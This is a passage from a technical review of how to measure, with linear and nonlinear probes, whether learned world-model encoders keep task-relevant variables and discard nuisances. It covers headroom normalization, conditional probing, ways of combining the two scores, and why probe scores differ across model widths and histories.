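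Training generally made the target feature easier to decode and the other features harder, but probe accuracy on the irrelevant features stayed above chance. This accuracy didn't mean that the network had learned to represent those features, since training had partly suppressed them. Correlation between features affected suppression less than Hermann and Lampinen expected. They made a second feature match the target in 10% to 90% of images, where 10% meant no correlation. Suppression was roughly constant until the correlation became very high, and at 90% the second feature was slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network. When two features predicted the label perfectly, one of them was sometimes harder to decode after training than before. A score below the untrained baseline therefore shows that training made a variable harder to decode, which can happen to relevant variables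 as well as nuisances.

Belinkov describes a stricter version of this baseline, in which researchers train the model on data where the variable never changes. For the arm, this would mean training a second encoder against a single background and then probing it on varied ones. This encoder would learn the rest of the task, but encoding brightness would not help it during training. In the language experiments Belinkov reports, probes could still predict a property that had been useless to the model during training.

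The encoder's score should also be compared with that of the same linear probe fit directly to the pixels. The average brightness of the background is nearly a linear function of the pixels, so a probe on them should score close to 1, and an encoder that scores 0.9 has made brightness slightly harder to decode linearly. If the nuisance is the position of a distracting object, a linear probe on the pixels may do badly. In that case, an encoder that scores 0.9 would have made the position much easier to decode linearly. A flexible model trained on the pixels can be used to estimate how much of the variable is recoverable from the input by any method. Belinkov calls such upper bounds skylines.

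### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a lower and an upper reference point on one scale. The floor is the R-squared that the best possible predictor can reach from a declared set of simpler inputs O. The ceiling is what the best possible predictor can reach from the full input I, which includes O. For a target T,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

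Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over the data. The difference between the ceiling and the floor is the headroom. Garg then expresses the probe's score as a share of the headroom:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

U is 0 when the probe does no better than prediction from the simpler inputs and 1 when it recovers everything the full input reveals. It can be negative because a representation may discard information that the simpler inputs contain.

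The main experiment uses small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies. Each study reports an estimated effect and its sampling variance, and the model predicts the overall effect. To weight the studies properly, it also has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which it never observes. The probe target is the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both the sampling variances and this hidden variation. The floor uses the sampling variances alone, while the ceiling uses the variances and the estimated effects. Because the data are simulated, both can be calculated by numerical integration. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise mattered more than the hidden variation. The results for the largest model were as follows:

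| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The shifted data contain much less information about the target, and the representation contained about the same share of it as before, although the raw scores alone would suggest that the representation had deteriorated. The model still performed worse. Its squared error rose twelvefold, and the ratio of its error to that of an ideal estimator that knows the hidden variation rose from 1.03 to 2.08. Part of that increase is unavoidable because the model has to infer the variation from noisier data, but the model may also have used its information less well, and a stable U doesn't rule this out.

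The headroom can vanish in two ways. In the first, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, the target stops depending on the hidden variable, so the simpler inputs predict the target almost as well as the full input and the floor rises to the ceiling. In the second, weak identification, the input stops revealing the hidden variable and the ceiling falls to the floor. In the experiment, the headroom shrank from 0.81 to 0.37, mostly because the ceiling fell. When the headroom is close to zero, a probe score cannot show whether the representation contains anything beyond the simpler inputs.

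### Published probes measured against a floor

Garg also recalculated some well-known results on language models. The floors came from simple descriptions of the input, such as short letter sequences in a place name or word counts in a conversation. One set of results concerns a transformer trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. There the floor knew who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. The ceiling was set to 1 throughout. Scores are R-squared for places and accuracy for the rest, and ranges cover a smaller and a larger version of Llama-2:

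| Probe target | Floor | Probe score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | −0.17 to 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (linear) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (linear) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Age of the user in a conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
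| Education of the user | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The spelling of a name accounts for much of the score for places worldwide, but the probes score well above what spelling alone achieves. In New York City they don't, perhaps because many of the names include boroughs and numbers. The linear Othello probe for black and white does worse than a method that never flips a disc. But when the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe recovers the board almost perfectly, so the model's activations do contain the effect of the flips. Simple word and letter counts predict user attributes about as well as the model's activations do, but this doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the model being probed, wrote the conversations by playing users with given attributes, so the text contained evidence of those attributes by design.

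Errors in the floor or ceiling distort these normalized scores. If the estimated ceiling is too low, U is too high. U is also too high if the floor is too low and the probe scores below the ceiling, and a stronger predictor using the simple inputs might raise the floor. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes U too low for probes above the floor. The score also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. For education, a difference of about one percentage point produced a U of −0.24. Garg recommends stating the target and both sets of inputs before looking at the probe scores, and trying several floors if no single choice is obvious. In the Othello case, using only the move number and the square's position gave a floor of 0.62, which changed the U of the linear probe for black and white from −0.30 to 0.33.

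### Applying the normalization to nuisances

Garg developed the method for variables that a model is supposed to compute. Extending it to nuisances requires a different floor. For the background brightness n, the floor is how well n can be predicted from the relevant variables s, and the ceiling is how well it can be predicted from the input. With this floor, an encoder that keeps only s correctly gets a U of 0.

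In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the floor is 0.36. If every frame shows the background clearly, the ceiling is 1. A nuisance R-squared of 0.52 then gives

U = (0.52 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.25.

If the representation also keeps the angle in full, it contains a quarter of the variation in brightness that the angle doesn't explain. Someone looking only at the raw score of 0.52 would have concluded that it contains twice as much.

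Headroom can be lost in both ways here. If the background's darkening is almost perfectly correlated with the arm, the floor approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.95, the floor is 0.90 and the headroom is about 0.10, so an error of 0.02 in R-squared changes U by 0.2. If the frames contain little information about the nuisance, the ceiling is low. For the velocity of a background object in a single sharp frame, the ceiling can be close to 0, and a low nuisance score then reflects information missing from the frame rather than information the encoder discarded.

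The floor should come from a flexible model, even when the probe is linear. Suppose the background brightens as the arm moves away from the centre, so that n = s². If s is symmetric around zero, a linear regression from s to n has an R-squared of 0, which would give a floor of 0. An encoder that outputs s and s² would score 1 on the nuisance and appear to retain all of it, although it encodes only the angle. Garg uses held-out data to choose among ridge regression, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network, a procedure that would detect the relation here.

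In a simulator, it is easier to draw the background independently of the arm when collecting the probing data, which makes the floor 0. But if the two were correlated during training, many of these frames will look unlike anything the encoder has seen, and it may encode the background differently in them. In that case, scores on both independent and correlated data are worth reporting.

### Adding the relevant variables to the probe

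Comparing a probe on z with a floor from s works well only if z keeps s. An encoder that outputs a constant retains nothing, yet its U in the running example is −0.36/0.64, or −0.56. Worse, an encoder can lose the angle, keep much of the background and still fall below the floor.

For example, the brightness can be written as n = 0.6·s + 0.8·u, where s and u are independent and have variance 1. (The sign of the correlation makes no difference.) Here u is the part of the brightness that the angle doesn't imply. Suppose the encoder drops s and outputs a noisy copy of u, from which a linear probe can recover half of u's variance. The nuisance R-squared is then 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. This is below the floor of 0.36, so U is −0.06, and the half of u's variance that the probe can recover seems to have disappeared.

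Conditional probing repairs this by giving s to the probe as well. One fits a first probe on s and a second on s and z together, and measures how much z adds. As Garg explains, Hewitt and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 to find out what the deeper layers of a language model add to its word embeddings. A plain comparison of layers penalized the deeper ones for forgetting which word they had started from, even when they had added information about its context. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives a conditional version of U:

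conditional U = (R² from s and z − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The table compares the two versions for five encoders, with a floor of 0.36 and a ceiling of 1 in each case:

| What z contains | R² from z | U | R² from s and z | Conditional U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s only | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| s and 25% of u | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 81% of u, without s | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 50% of u, without s | 0.32 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
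| Nothing | 0 | −0.56 | 0.36 | 0 |

The second and third encoders have the same nuisance R-squared and U, but one retains a quarter of u and the other about four fifths. Only the conditional version distinguishes them. It is also closer to the requirement that I(z; n | s) be zero, because it measures how much z improves a linear prediction of n that already uses s.

Garg proves that, with unlimited data and the best possible predictors, U can never exceed the conditional version. U can therefore understate what a representation adds but not overstate it, which makes it a cautious measure for a variable that the model is supposed to represent. For a nuisance, understatement makes the encoder look as if it has discarded more than it has, so the conditional version is safer unless a separate probe shows that z keeps s almost completely.

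If n depends nonlinearly on s, adding s itself to a linear probe isn't enough. One can instead train a flexible model to predict n from s and add its prediction as an extra input, as long as each episode's prediction comes from a model that wasn't trained on that episode. An encoder that outputs only functions of s, such as s and s², then gives no improvement over the floor.

The gain still has to be divided by the headroom before one compares datasets. In the experiment with simulated studies, Garg repeated the analysis with linear probes throughout. The conditional gain fell by almost half, from 0.58 on the original data to 0.31 on the shifted data, but the headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional U was 0.95 on both.

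## Combining relevant and nuisance scores into one abstraction measure

A nuisance R-squared can't measure abstraction without a relevant R-squared beside it, because an encoder that has collapsed, meaning it outputs the same vector for every frame, gets a perfect nuisance score. A probe can't predict the background brightness from a constant vector, so the nuisance R-squared and the conditional U are both 0. But the vector doesn't contain the joint angle either, so it isn't an abstraction of the frame.

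Trained encoders can come close to this. Quellec (2026), in *Constrained latent state modeling*, simulated a point moving around a box and gave encoders 12 measurements of it, some of which depended on sensor settings that changed between episodes. The nuisance variable was which of four kinds of settings an episode had. A nonlinear classifier identified the kind from z with 51% accuracy for an encoder trained only to make its next latent state predictable, and 52% for one trained on a mixture of objectives, against 25% by chance. Despite these similar nuisance scores, the encoders differed greatly in how well linear probes recovered the point's position and velocity, with an R-squared of 0.09 for the encoder trained only on predictability and 0.65 for the one trained on the mixture.

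A relevant score alone isn't enough either, because an encoder can get a high one without discarding any information. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on neural codes in the brain, gives the extreme case of the raw input, which always contains whatever the task requires.

*ConTraIRL* (2026) reports accuracy on both relevant and nuisance information for two encoders used in learning from demonstrations. The first is meant to keep an environment's dynamics and drop the goal, and its output predicted the dynamics with 94.8% accuracy and the goal with 43.6%. The second is meant to do the reverse, and its output predicted the goal with 97.1% accuracy and the dynamics with 34.5%.

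### Four ways to combine the scores

Let R²(s) be the relevant score and R²(n) the nuisance score. There are three simple formulas, and one can also do without a formula:

- The difference, R²(s) − R²(n). Higher is better, and an ideal encoder scores 1.
- The ratio, R²(n) / R²(s). Lower is better, and an ideal encoder scores 0.
- The unexplained-share ratio, (1 − R²(n)) / (1 − R²(s)). It compares the shares of variance that the two probes fail to predict. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit.
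- A plot with R²(s) on one axis and R²(n) on the other, in which each encoder is a point.

The formulas can disagree completely, as three made-up encoders show:

| Encoder | R²(s) | R²(n) | Difference | Ratio | Unexplained-share ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 12 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 4.5 |

The ratio ranks A first, the difference ranks C first, and the unexplained-share ratio ranks B first. Each formula implies a judgement about how much relevant information to give up in order to remove nuisance information.

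The difference gives a point of R-squared the same weight everywhere on both scales. Going from B to C lowers the relevant score by 0.15 and the nuisance score by 0.30, so it counts as an improvement. Adding a weight λ, as in R²(s) − λR²(n), makes this trade-off explicit. B ranks first if λ is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 7.5, and A if it is higher. Someone who needs to hide a patient's identity might choose a large λ, and someone whose planner is hardly affected by the background might choose a small one.

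The ratio doesn't penalize losing relevant information as long as nuisance information falls in proportion. Any encoder with a nuisance score of exactly 0 gets a ratio of 0, the intended best value, however little relevant information it keeps, so the collapse problem returns. The ratio is also unstable near collapse. A relevant score of 0.002 and a nuisance score of −0.004, both just noise, give a ratio of −2, which counts as better than 0.

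The unexplained-share ratio is highly sensitive to precision in the relevant variable. If B dropped its nuisance information completely, its score would rise from 12 to 20, but raising its relevant R-squared from 0.95 to 0.97 would do the same. An encoder that keeps nearly everything, with scores of 0.99 and 0.80, also gets 20, higher than both B and C. The jointly Gaussian case shows why. The mutual information between z and a variable is then −½ ln(1 − R²), so half the logarithm of the ratio equals I(z; s) − I(z; n), which is 1.24 nats for B and 0.75 for C. Recovering a continuous variable exactly takes infinite information, so the measure has no upper limit.

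Another option is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either input is low. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses it to score methods that remove concepts from image generators, combining the removal's robustness to attacks with image quality after removal. The harmonic mean of R²(s) and 1 − R²(n) is 0.10 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.85 for C. A collapsed encoder and one that keeps everything both score 0.

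Readers have to judge the trade-off from the plot themselves, because none of the three encoders is at least as good as another on both axes. All three therefore lie on the Pareto front. To choose one, it helps to set a minimum relevant score and take the encoder with the lowest nuisance score among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.75 the choice is C, and with 0.90 it is B. *MANCE* (2026) applies this rule to methods that edit a representation to erase a concept. It limits how much accuracy an edit may lose on a control concept and reports the edit with the least leakage within that limit. It also reports how often each method meets the limit, since low average leakage over a few favourable settings is weak evidence.

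If one model has both the best relevant score and the best nuisance score, the choice of formula for combining them doesn't matter. Among the 16 models that Quellec tabulates, one had both the highest state R-squared, 0.85, and the lowest nuisance accuracy, 27%. But when the classifier also received the true state, as in conditional probing, its accuracy on this model rose to 53%. Under this stricter nuisance score, another model had the lowest accuracy, 35%, but its state R-squared was 0.79, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the formula.

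### What the measures inherit from R-squared

All these measures depend on the representation only through its two R-squared values. With least-squares probes, they therefore don't change under invertible affine transformations of the representation or changes in the units of s or n. They also don't measure the size of an encoding, and they depend on how widely each variable varies, so sampling the nuisance over a narrower range can improve the combined score without any change to the encoder.

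If both ceilings are 1, headroom normalization multiplies every encoder's unexplained-share ratio by the same constant, so the ranking by that ratio stays the same. However, normalization can change the ranking under the difference formula. For example, with a floor of 0.6 for the relevant variable and 0 for the nuisance, B would overtake C.

### Averaging over several variables

Most tests have several relevant and several nuisance variables, so each group's scores have to be summarized before the two groups are combined, usually by taking the mean. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026), for example, averages the correlation between probe predictions and true values over all the physical quantities in an environment. A mean R-squared roughly measures what share of the listed variables the encoder keeps. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, confirmed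 this with artificial encoders that kept m out of d independent variables and dropped the rest. The mean was about m/d.

The result therefore depends on how the list is written. Suppose an encoder has a relevant score of 0.9 and nuisance scores of 0.8 for the background brightness and 0 for the camera position. Someone could also record the brightness separately in the four corners of the image, which all brighten together, or list the camera's three coordinates separately:

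| Nuisance labels | Mean R²(n) | Highest R²(n) | Difference, using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, camera position | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Brightness in four corners, camera position | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Brightness, three camera coordinates | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. Counting all four as separate variables gives some of the same information extra weight.

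In a simulator, one can avoid this by grouping the labels according to the variables that the simulator draws independently, averaging within each group and then across groups. Another remedy is to score all k nuisance labels jointly, treating n as a vector:

(1/k) · trace[Cov(n)⁻¹ Cov(n, z) Cov(z)⁻¹ Cov(z, n)].

For a single label, this is the ordinary R-squared. For several, it is the average squared canonical correlation, and replacing the labels with invertible linear combinations of themselves doesn't change it. Exact duplicate labels make Cov(n) impossible to invert, so they have to be removed first. Near-duplicates remain a problem because a tiny difference in brightness between two corners counts as a full dimension.

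A worst-case summary takes the lowest relevant score and the highest nuisance score. Duplicating a label doesn't change it, and it reveals failures that a mean can hide. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) reports linear probe scores for a task whose state has nine components. For one orientation component, LeWorldModel scored 0.26 and another encoder, SCALE, scored 0.99. A model that scored 0.26 on that component and 1 on the other eight would still have a mean of 0.92. However, a single bad label can decide the worst-case result. If the list of relevant variables includes velocity and the encoder sees one frame at a time, the lowest relevant score will be about 0 whatever else the encoder keeps. The highest of many noisy nuisance scores also tends to be too high.

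Weighting by variance has the problem with units described earlier. Quellec's state scores are weighted this way, so they depend on how widely position and velocity vary in the simulator's units. The widely used scikit-learn function *r2_score* averages R-squared equally across outputs by default, but offers variance weighting as an option. If a variable is constant in the test data, its R-squared is undefined, and by default the function returns 1 for exact predictions and 0 otherwise. A nuisance that someone forgot to vary could therefore appear perfectly retained and raise the average.

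The order of averaging and combining scores also matters, unless the measure is the difference between the relevant and nuisance scores. With two relevant variables scoring 0.99 and 0.50 and a nuisance score of 0, averaging the relevant scores first gives an unexplained-share ratio of 3.9. Computing a ratio for each variable and then averaging gives 51, almost entirely because of the variable that the encoder retains best.

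### Paired scores in *Dueling World Models*

*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) uses paired scores to test a method for separating the effects of an agent's actions from background motion. A world model predicts the next latent state for each possible action. The method subtracts the average of these predictions from each one, which cancels anything that happens regardless of the action and leaves the action channel.

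They tested it on simulated data with a controllable variable that the actions move and a nuisance that moves by itself. One ridge probe predicts the change in the controllable variable (they call this score "recover"), and another predicts the change in the nuisance ("reject", for which lower is better). They compared the method with a predictor that has a separate action part but no subtraction, and with a standard predictor that has no separate part. The ranges cover simulations with a fixed set of five actions, and the single values come from a version with continuous actions:

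| Predictor | Recover, five actions | Reject, five actions | Recover, continuous | Reject, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 to 0.04 | not reported | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Separate part, no subtraction | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| With subtraction | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The standard predictor's range is for nuisances with at least 16 dimensions. Li and colleagues omit its reject score there because recovery had already failed, so rejection no longer mattered. That is a reasonable response to the collapse problem, but the missing score would still be informative. In the continuous version it was 0.97, so the predictor's output contained the nuisance and almost nothing about the action. The difference measure gives this predictor −0.93, while a collapsed one would get 0.

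The reject score also depends on which property of the nuisance the probe predicts. Li and colleagues made the nuisance's motion increasingly random and scored the predictor without subtraction in two ways, by how well a probe could read the nuisance's change and how well it could read its state, meaning where it was:

| Predictability of the nuisance | Leak of its change | Leak of its state |
|---|---|---|
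| 1.00 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| 0.76 | 0.578 | 0.797 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.804 |

No model can predict a random change in the nuisance, so the change is missing from the output even if the model has not learned to ignore the nuisance, while the nuisance's state remains readable. With a relevant score of 0.80, the last row would give a difference of 0.78 if leakage is measured against the change and about 0 if it is measured against the state. Li and colleagues therefore measure leakage against the state whenever the nuisance is random. With the subtraction, state leakage was about zero at every level. But the nuisance cancels only if it does not depend on the action. When it did, the reject score in the continuous version rose from 0.00 to 0.19.

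They also used the difference measure, under the name "separation", on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses ten lanes of traffic. Here, separation is the R-squared for the player's own movement minus the R-squared for the traffic. It was 0.84 with their full method and −0.26 when the method's own subtraction step was left out. These scores describe only the action channel. A probe on the full latent state could still read the traffic with an R-squared of about 0.87, so the encoder had retained that information.

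Traffic is a nuisance variable if the goal is to isolate the effect of an action, but it is relevant if the goal is to play the game, because a collision pushes the player back. Liu, Huang and colleagues make this point about driving in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, where surrounding vehicles are outside the driver's control but still affect the reward. Classifying a variable as relevant or as a nuisance can change a combined score considerably. Suppose an encoder scores 0.9 on the car's own speed, 0.8 on the surrounding vehicles and 0 on distant scenery. Subtracting the mean nuisance score from the mean relevant score gives 0.85 if the vehicles count as relevant and 0.50 if they count as a nuisance.

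### Why disentanglement scores measure something else

Research on disentanglement uses similar regressions to test whether each known variable, or factor, has its own coordinates in z. The best-known scores are DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. One trains a regressor to predict each factor from z and then examines how much each coordinate contributes (*Measuring Disentanglement*, 2020). Disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor depends on only a few coordinates. To compute disentanglement, one scales each coordinate's contributions to add up to 1, subtracts their entropy from 1 and averages over coordinates, giving more weight to the important ones (*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020).

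An encoder that outputs the joint angle and the background brightness as two separate coordinates has a disentanglement of 1. Rotating its output by 45 degrees makes both coordinates equally useful for predicting both factors, so disentanglement falls to 0. The nuisance R-squared is 1 in both cases because both encoders retain the brightness. Informativeness measures how accurately the regressors predict the factors, and *DCI-ES* (2022) defines the overall score as an unweighted average across all factors. If each factor's score were its R-squared, an encoder that keeps the angle and drops the brightness, as an abstract one should, would have an overall informativeness of only about 0.5.

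*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) proposes a score called modularity, which is also high when each coordinate carries information about only one factor. Because modularity doesn't measure whether every factor is represented, the paper adds explicitness, the average AUROC of logistic classifiers that predict the factors' values from the whole of z. Explicitness is the closest of these scores to a linear probe score. Computing it separately for relevant and nuisance factors would give the two numbers needed to test abstraction, but the average over all factors increases when an encoder keeps nuisance information.

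A measure called an "abstraction score" may describe how a representation arranges information rather than how much it discards. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) defines the score as the cosine similarity between two directions in z, one that separates squares from circles among red images and one that separates them among blue images. An encoder that stores shape in one coordinate and colour in another gets a perfect score of 1, although it retains all the colour information.

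## Comparing probe scores between models

Rotating a representation changes its disentanglement score but not its nuisance R-squared. This matters when comparing two models, because training can produce networks that behave the same but use very different coordinates. Suppose one encoder for the robot arm outputs the joint angle and the background brightness as (s, n), while another outputs ((s + n)/10, (s − n)/10). The second network's next layer can undo the change with its weights, so both networks can move the arm identically. If their nuisance scores differed, the difference would come from the probe, because both encoders retain the same information.

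### Which probes give equivalent models the same score

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turn this idea into a rule for choosing probes. They start with two models that produce the same outputs for every input. Language models and most classifiers end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden vector z by a matrix Λ to get the output scores. Equal outputs therefore mean that

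Λ₁z₁(x) = Λ₂z₂(x) for every input x.

Assume that both hidden vectors have d dimensions, both matrices have rank d, and the vectors z₁(x) span all d dimensions. Multiplying a vector by a matrix of rank d loses no information about it, so we can solve for z₂ and get z₂ = Az₁, where A is invertible and the same for every input x. If the linear layers have bias terms, z₂ may also include a constant shift. So if two models have identical outputs, their vectors at this layer can differ only by an invertible affine map.

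Suppose a probe f predicts some property from z₁. Then f(A⁻¹z₂) predicts it from the other model's representation, with the same score on every input. A fair family of probes must therefore contain f(A⁻¹z) whenever it contains f(z). Otherwise a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in the other, even though both encode it equally well.

The family of all continuous functions meets this requirement, but probes that flexible could learn the task by themselves. Lee and Kondor therefore add a second requirement, that every probe in the family be a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that only polynomials up to a chosen degree satisfy both. Degree 1 gives linear probes with an intercept, and degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates. Small neural networks meet the first requirement, because their first layer can absorb A, but fail the second.

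The rule excludes probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates or products of coordinates. In one test, Lee and Kondor fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one with 50 terms to a 64-dimensional representation, then applied 20 random affine maps. They could convert the full probe to the new coordinates without changing its predictions. The sparse probe had to keep the same 50 terms, and its R-squared fell to −18.3.

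The theorem covers families of probes, not how the probes are fitted. A linear probe with a fixed ridge penalty belongs to an admissible family, but its score still changes when the representation is scaled down. The theorem also applies only to the layer before a linear output, in models of equal width. A world model usually passes z to a nonlinear predictor, so affine invariance needs a separate argument there.

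### What latent-prediction losses leave undetermined

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes LeWorldModel, train an encoder f and a predictor p to minimize the average of

|p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)|²,

where x_c is the context, such as the current frame, and x_t is the target, such as the next one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, consider what happens when an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates. The encoder becomes Af(x) and the predictor becomes A·p(A⁻¹z), so every error vector e becomes Ae. A loss of zero stays at zero. Otherwise the new loss lies between the old loss times the square of A's smallest singular value and the old loss times the square of its largest. A rotation leaves the loss exactly the same, while shrinking the representation tenfold divides it by 100. Loss values from two such models are therefore not comparable.

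In practice, training includes extra terms that stop the representation from shrinking and also limit how far it can stretch. The regularizer from *LeJEPA*, which LeWorldModel uses, pushes the distribution of z towards a standard Gaussian. *DSReg* (2026) cites a theorem by Klindt and colleagues that, under suitable Gaussian assumptions about the world, this leaves only a rotation undetermined.

*SJEPA* (2026) proves that any one-to-one map of the latent space, even a nonlinear one, leaves a model's predictions equivalent if the predictor changes to match. Such a map can change linear probe scores. Mikulasch and Zenke's *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gives conditions under which training recovers the true variables up to an affine map, including Gaussian prediction errors and an encoder that is invertible on the data. But an invertible encoder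 retains every nuisance that affects the observation, so this result doesn't cover an encoder that has dropped one. Probe scores should therefore at least be invariant to affine maps, but even then two models that predict equally well can still get different linear scores.

Real models come fairly close to the linear case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained separate JEPAs on images of the same objects from viewpoints 160 degrees apart, and a linear map from one representation to the other had a held-out R-squared of 0.89. Their comparison with other training methods also shows that raw errors can mislead. The mean squared error of such a map was 93.6 for DINO and 0.11 for SimCLR, two other image-learning methods, but DINO had the higher R-squared, at 0.81 compared with 0.68. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the scale and shape of the representations.

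### What affine invariance does not equalize

Affine invariance doesn't make probe scores comparable between models with latent vectors of different widths, because an invertible linear map can't change the number of dimensions. For example, suppose an untrained linear encoder keeps K random directions of an observation with p independent, equally variable directions. A linear probe on its output predicts any linear feature of the observation with an average R-squared of K/p. If p is 1,000, an encoder with 192 dimensions scores 0.19 and one with 512 scores 0.51. Width alone makes the second encoder look better at keeping relevant variables and worse at discarding nuisances.

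Nonlinear layers can make this effect stronger. Kutluozen and colleagues turned two variables into 256 random cosine features and passed these through an untrained network. The R-squared for the two variables rose with output width and was close to 1 at about 100 dimensions, where it no longer distinguished untrained networks from trained ones. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports a similar result for game screens. Linear probes on the 3,136 outputs of six frozen random encoders predicted the positions of a ball and two paddles with R-squared values between 0.83 and 0.985.

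The measured advantage of one training method over another can also depend on latent width. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, used simulated observations with two signal coordinates that respond to actions and 100 distractor coordinates that are redrawn at random at every step. All 102 have about the same variance, so training a model to reconstruct them does not favour the signal. The model recovered the signal only when its latent vector was nearly as wide as the observation. When they added an objective that rewards latents for being predictable over time, the model recovered the signal at every width they tried.

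Linear probes also lose more held-out accuracy on wider representations when samples are limited. If a linear function of z accounts for half of a variable's variance, an unpenalized probe fitted to 5,000 independent, roughly Gaussian samples has an expected held-out score of about 0.48 at a width of 192 and 0.28 at a width of 1,536. Two encoders of these widths that retain the same amount of information about background brightness would then differ in score by about 0.20, and the wider one would look more abstract.

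Reporting the best score across all layers can favour deeper models, because they have more chances to get a high score by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and choosing the layer on separate data from the data used for the final score. The bias was small in that study, with peak accuracy between 0.001 and 0.019 above the accuracy at the layer chosen this way. When probing for nuisance information, the danger is choosing the layer with the lowest score. It is better to decide beforehand to probe the vector that the planner or predictor uses.

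Probe scores also depend on the time step, because a predictor's output describes the next frame and an encoder's output describes the current one. If a nuisance changes partly at random, the best possible score is lower when the probe has to predict its next value than when it has to recover the current one. The best possible score also depends on how much history z contains, because a single frame doesn't reveal velocity.

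### Three world models with different widths and histories

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider faced most of these differences at once. They compared LeWorldModel with TD-MPC2, which learns to predict latents and rewards, and DreamerV3, which also reconstructs its observations. The models' latent widths are 192, 512 and 1,536, respectively. TD-MPC2 receives three frames at a time, DreamerV3 has a memory that it updates with each frame, and LeWorldModel encodes each frame separately and predicts from three of them. The researchers trained each model on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, three simple control tasks. One version of each model received images and another received the true state, which includes velocities.

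Their main probes were small neural networks with two hidden layers. For the image version of LeWorldModel, they used a windowed probe, which takes three consecutive latent vectors. This gives LeWorldModel a history comparable to that of the other two models, but it also changes what the score means. Even if each vector contains only positions, the probe can calculate velocity from the differences between them. The score therefore describes what the three vectors contain together and can't be read as a property of a single z.

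To put all the variables on one scale, the paper divides each probe's mean absolute error by the error of a control probe. The control received the true state but trained on shuffled labels, so it could do little better than guess. All models shared the same control for a given task and variable. This is a good choice because a separate control trained on each model's representation would overfit the shuffled labels more easily when the representation is wide, which would increase the control's error and make the real probe look better by comparison. The shared control doesn't correct for the probe's own capacity, though. It mostly removes the units, and the paper also reports errors in physical units.

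Position errors were between 0% and 7% of the control's error in most conditions, with little difference between image and state inputs. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% and were consistently larger for models trained on images. On CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also varied the history and supplied the true velocity to some models. These are the velocity errors as percentages of the control's:

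| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Images, usual history | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Images, one frame | not tested | 130.6 | 130.4 |
| Images, usual history, plus true velocity | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Images, one frame, plus true velocity | not tested | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With the usual history, the three models are within two percentage points of each other. Cutting the history to one frame raised the error more than tenfold in both models tested this way. In a comparison between a one-frame model and a three-frame model, the difference in history would affect the error far more than any difference in training method. The same would apply when probing for a nuisance such as the speed of background traffic.

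The models differ in width, image resolution and training data, so the study doesn't show which training objective produces the best representation. For example, LeWorldModel trained on 2,000 recorded episodes, while the other two trained on up to a million steps they collected themselves. Comparisons within one model, such as images against true states, provide stronger evidence.

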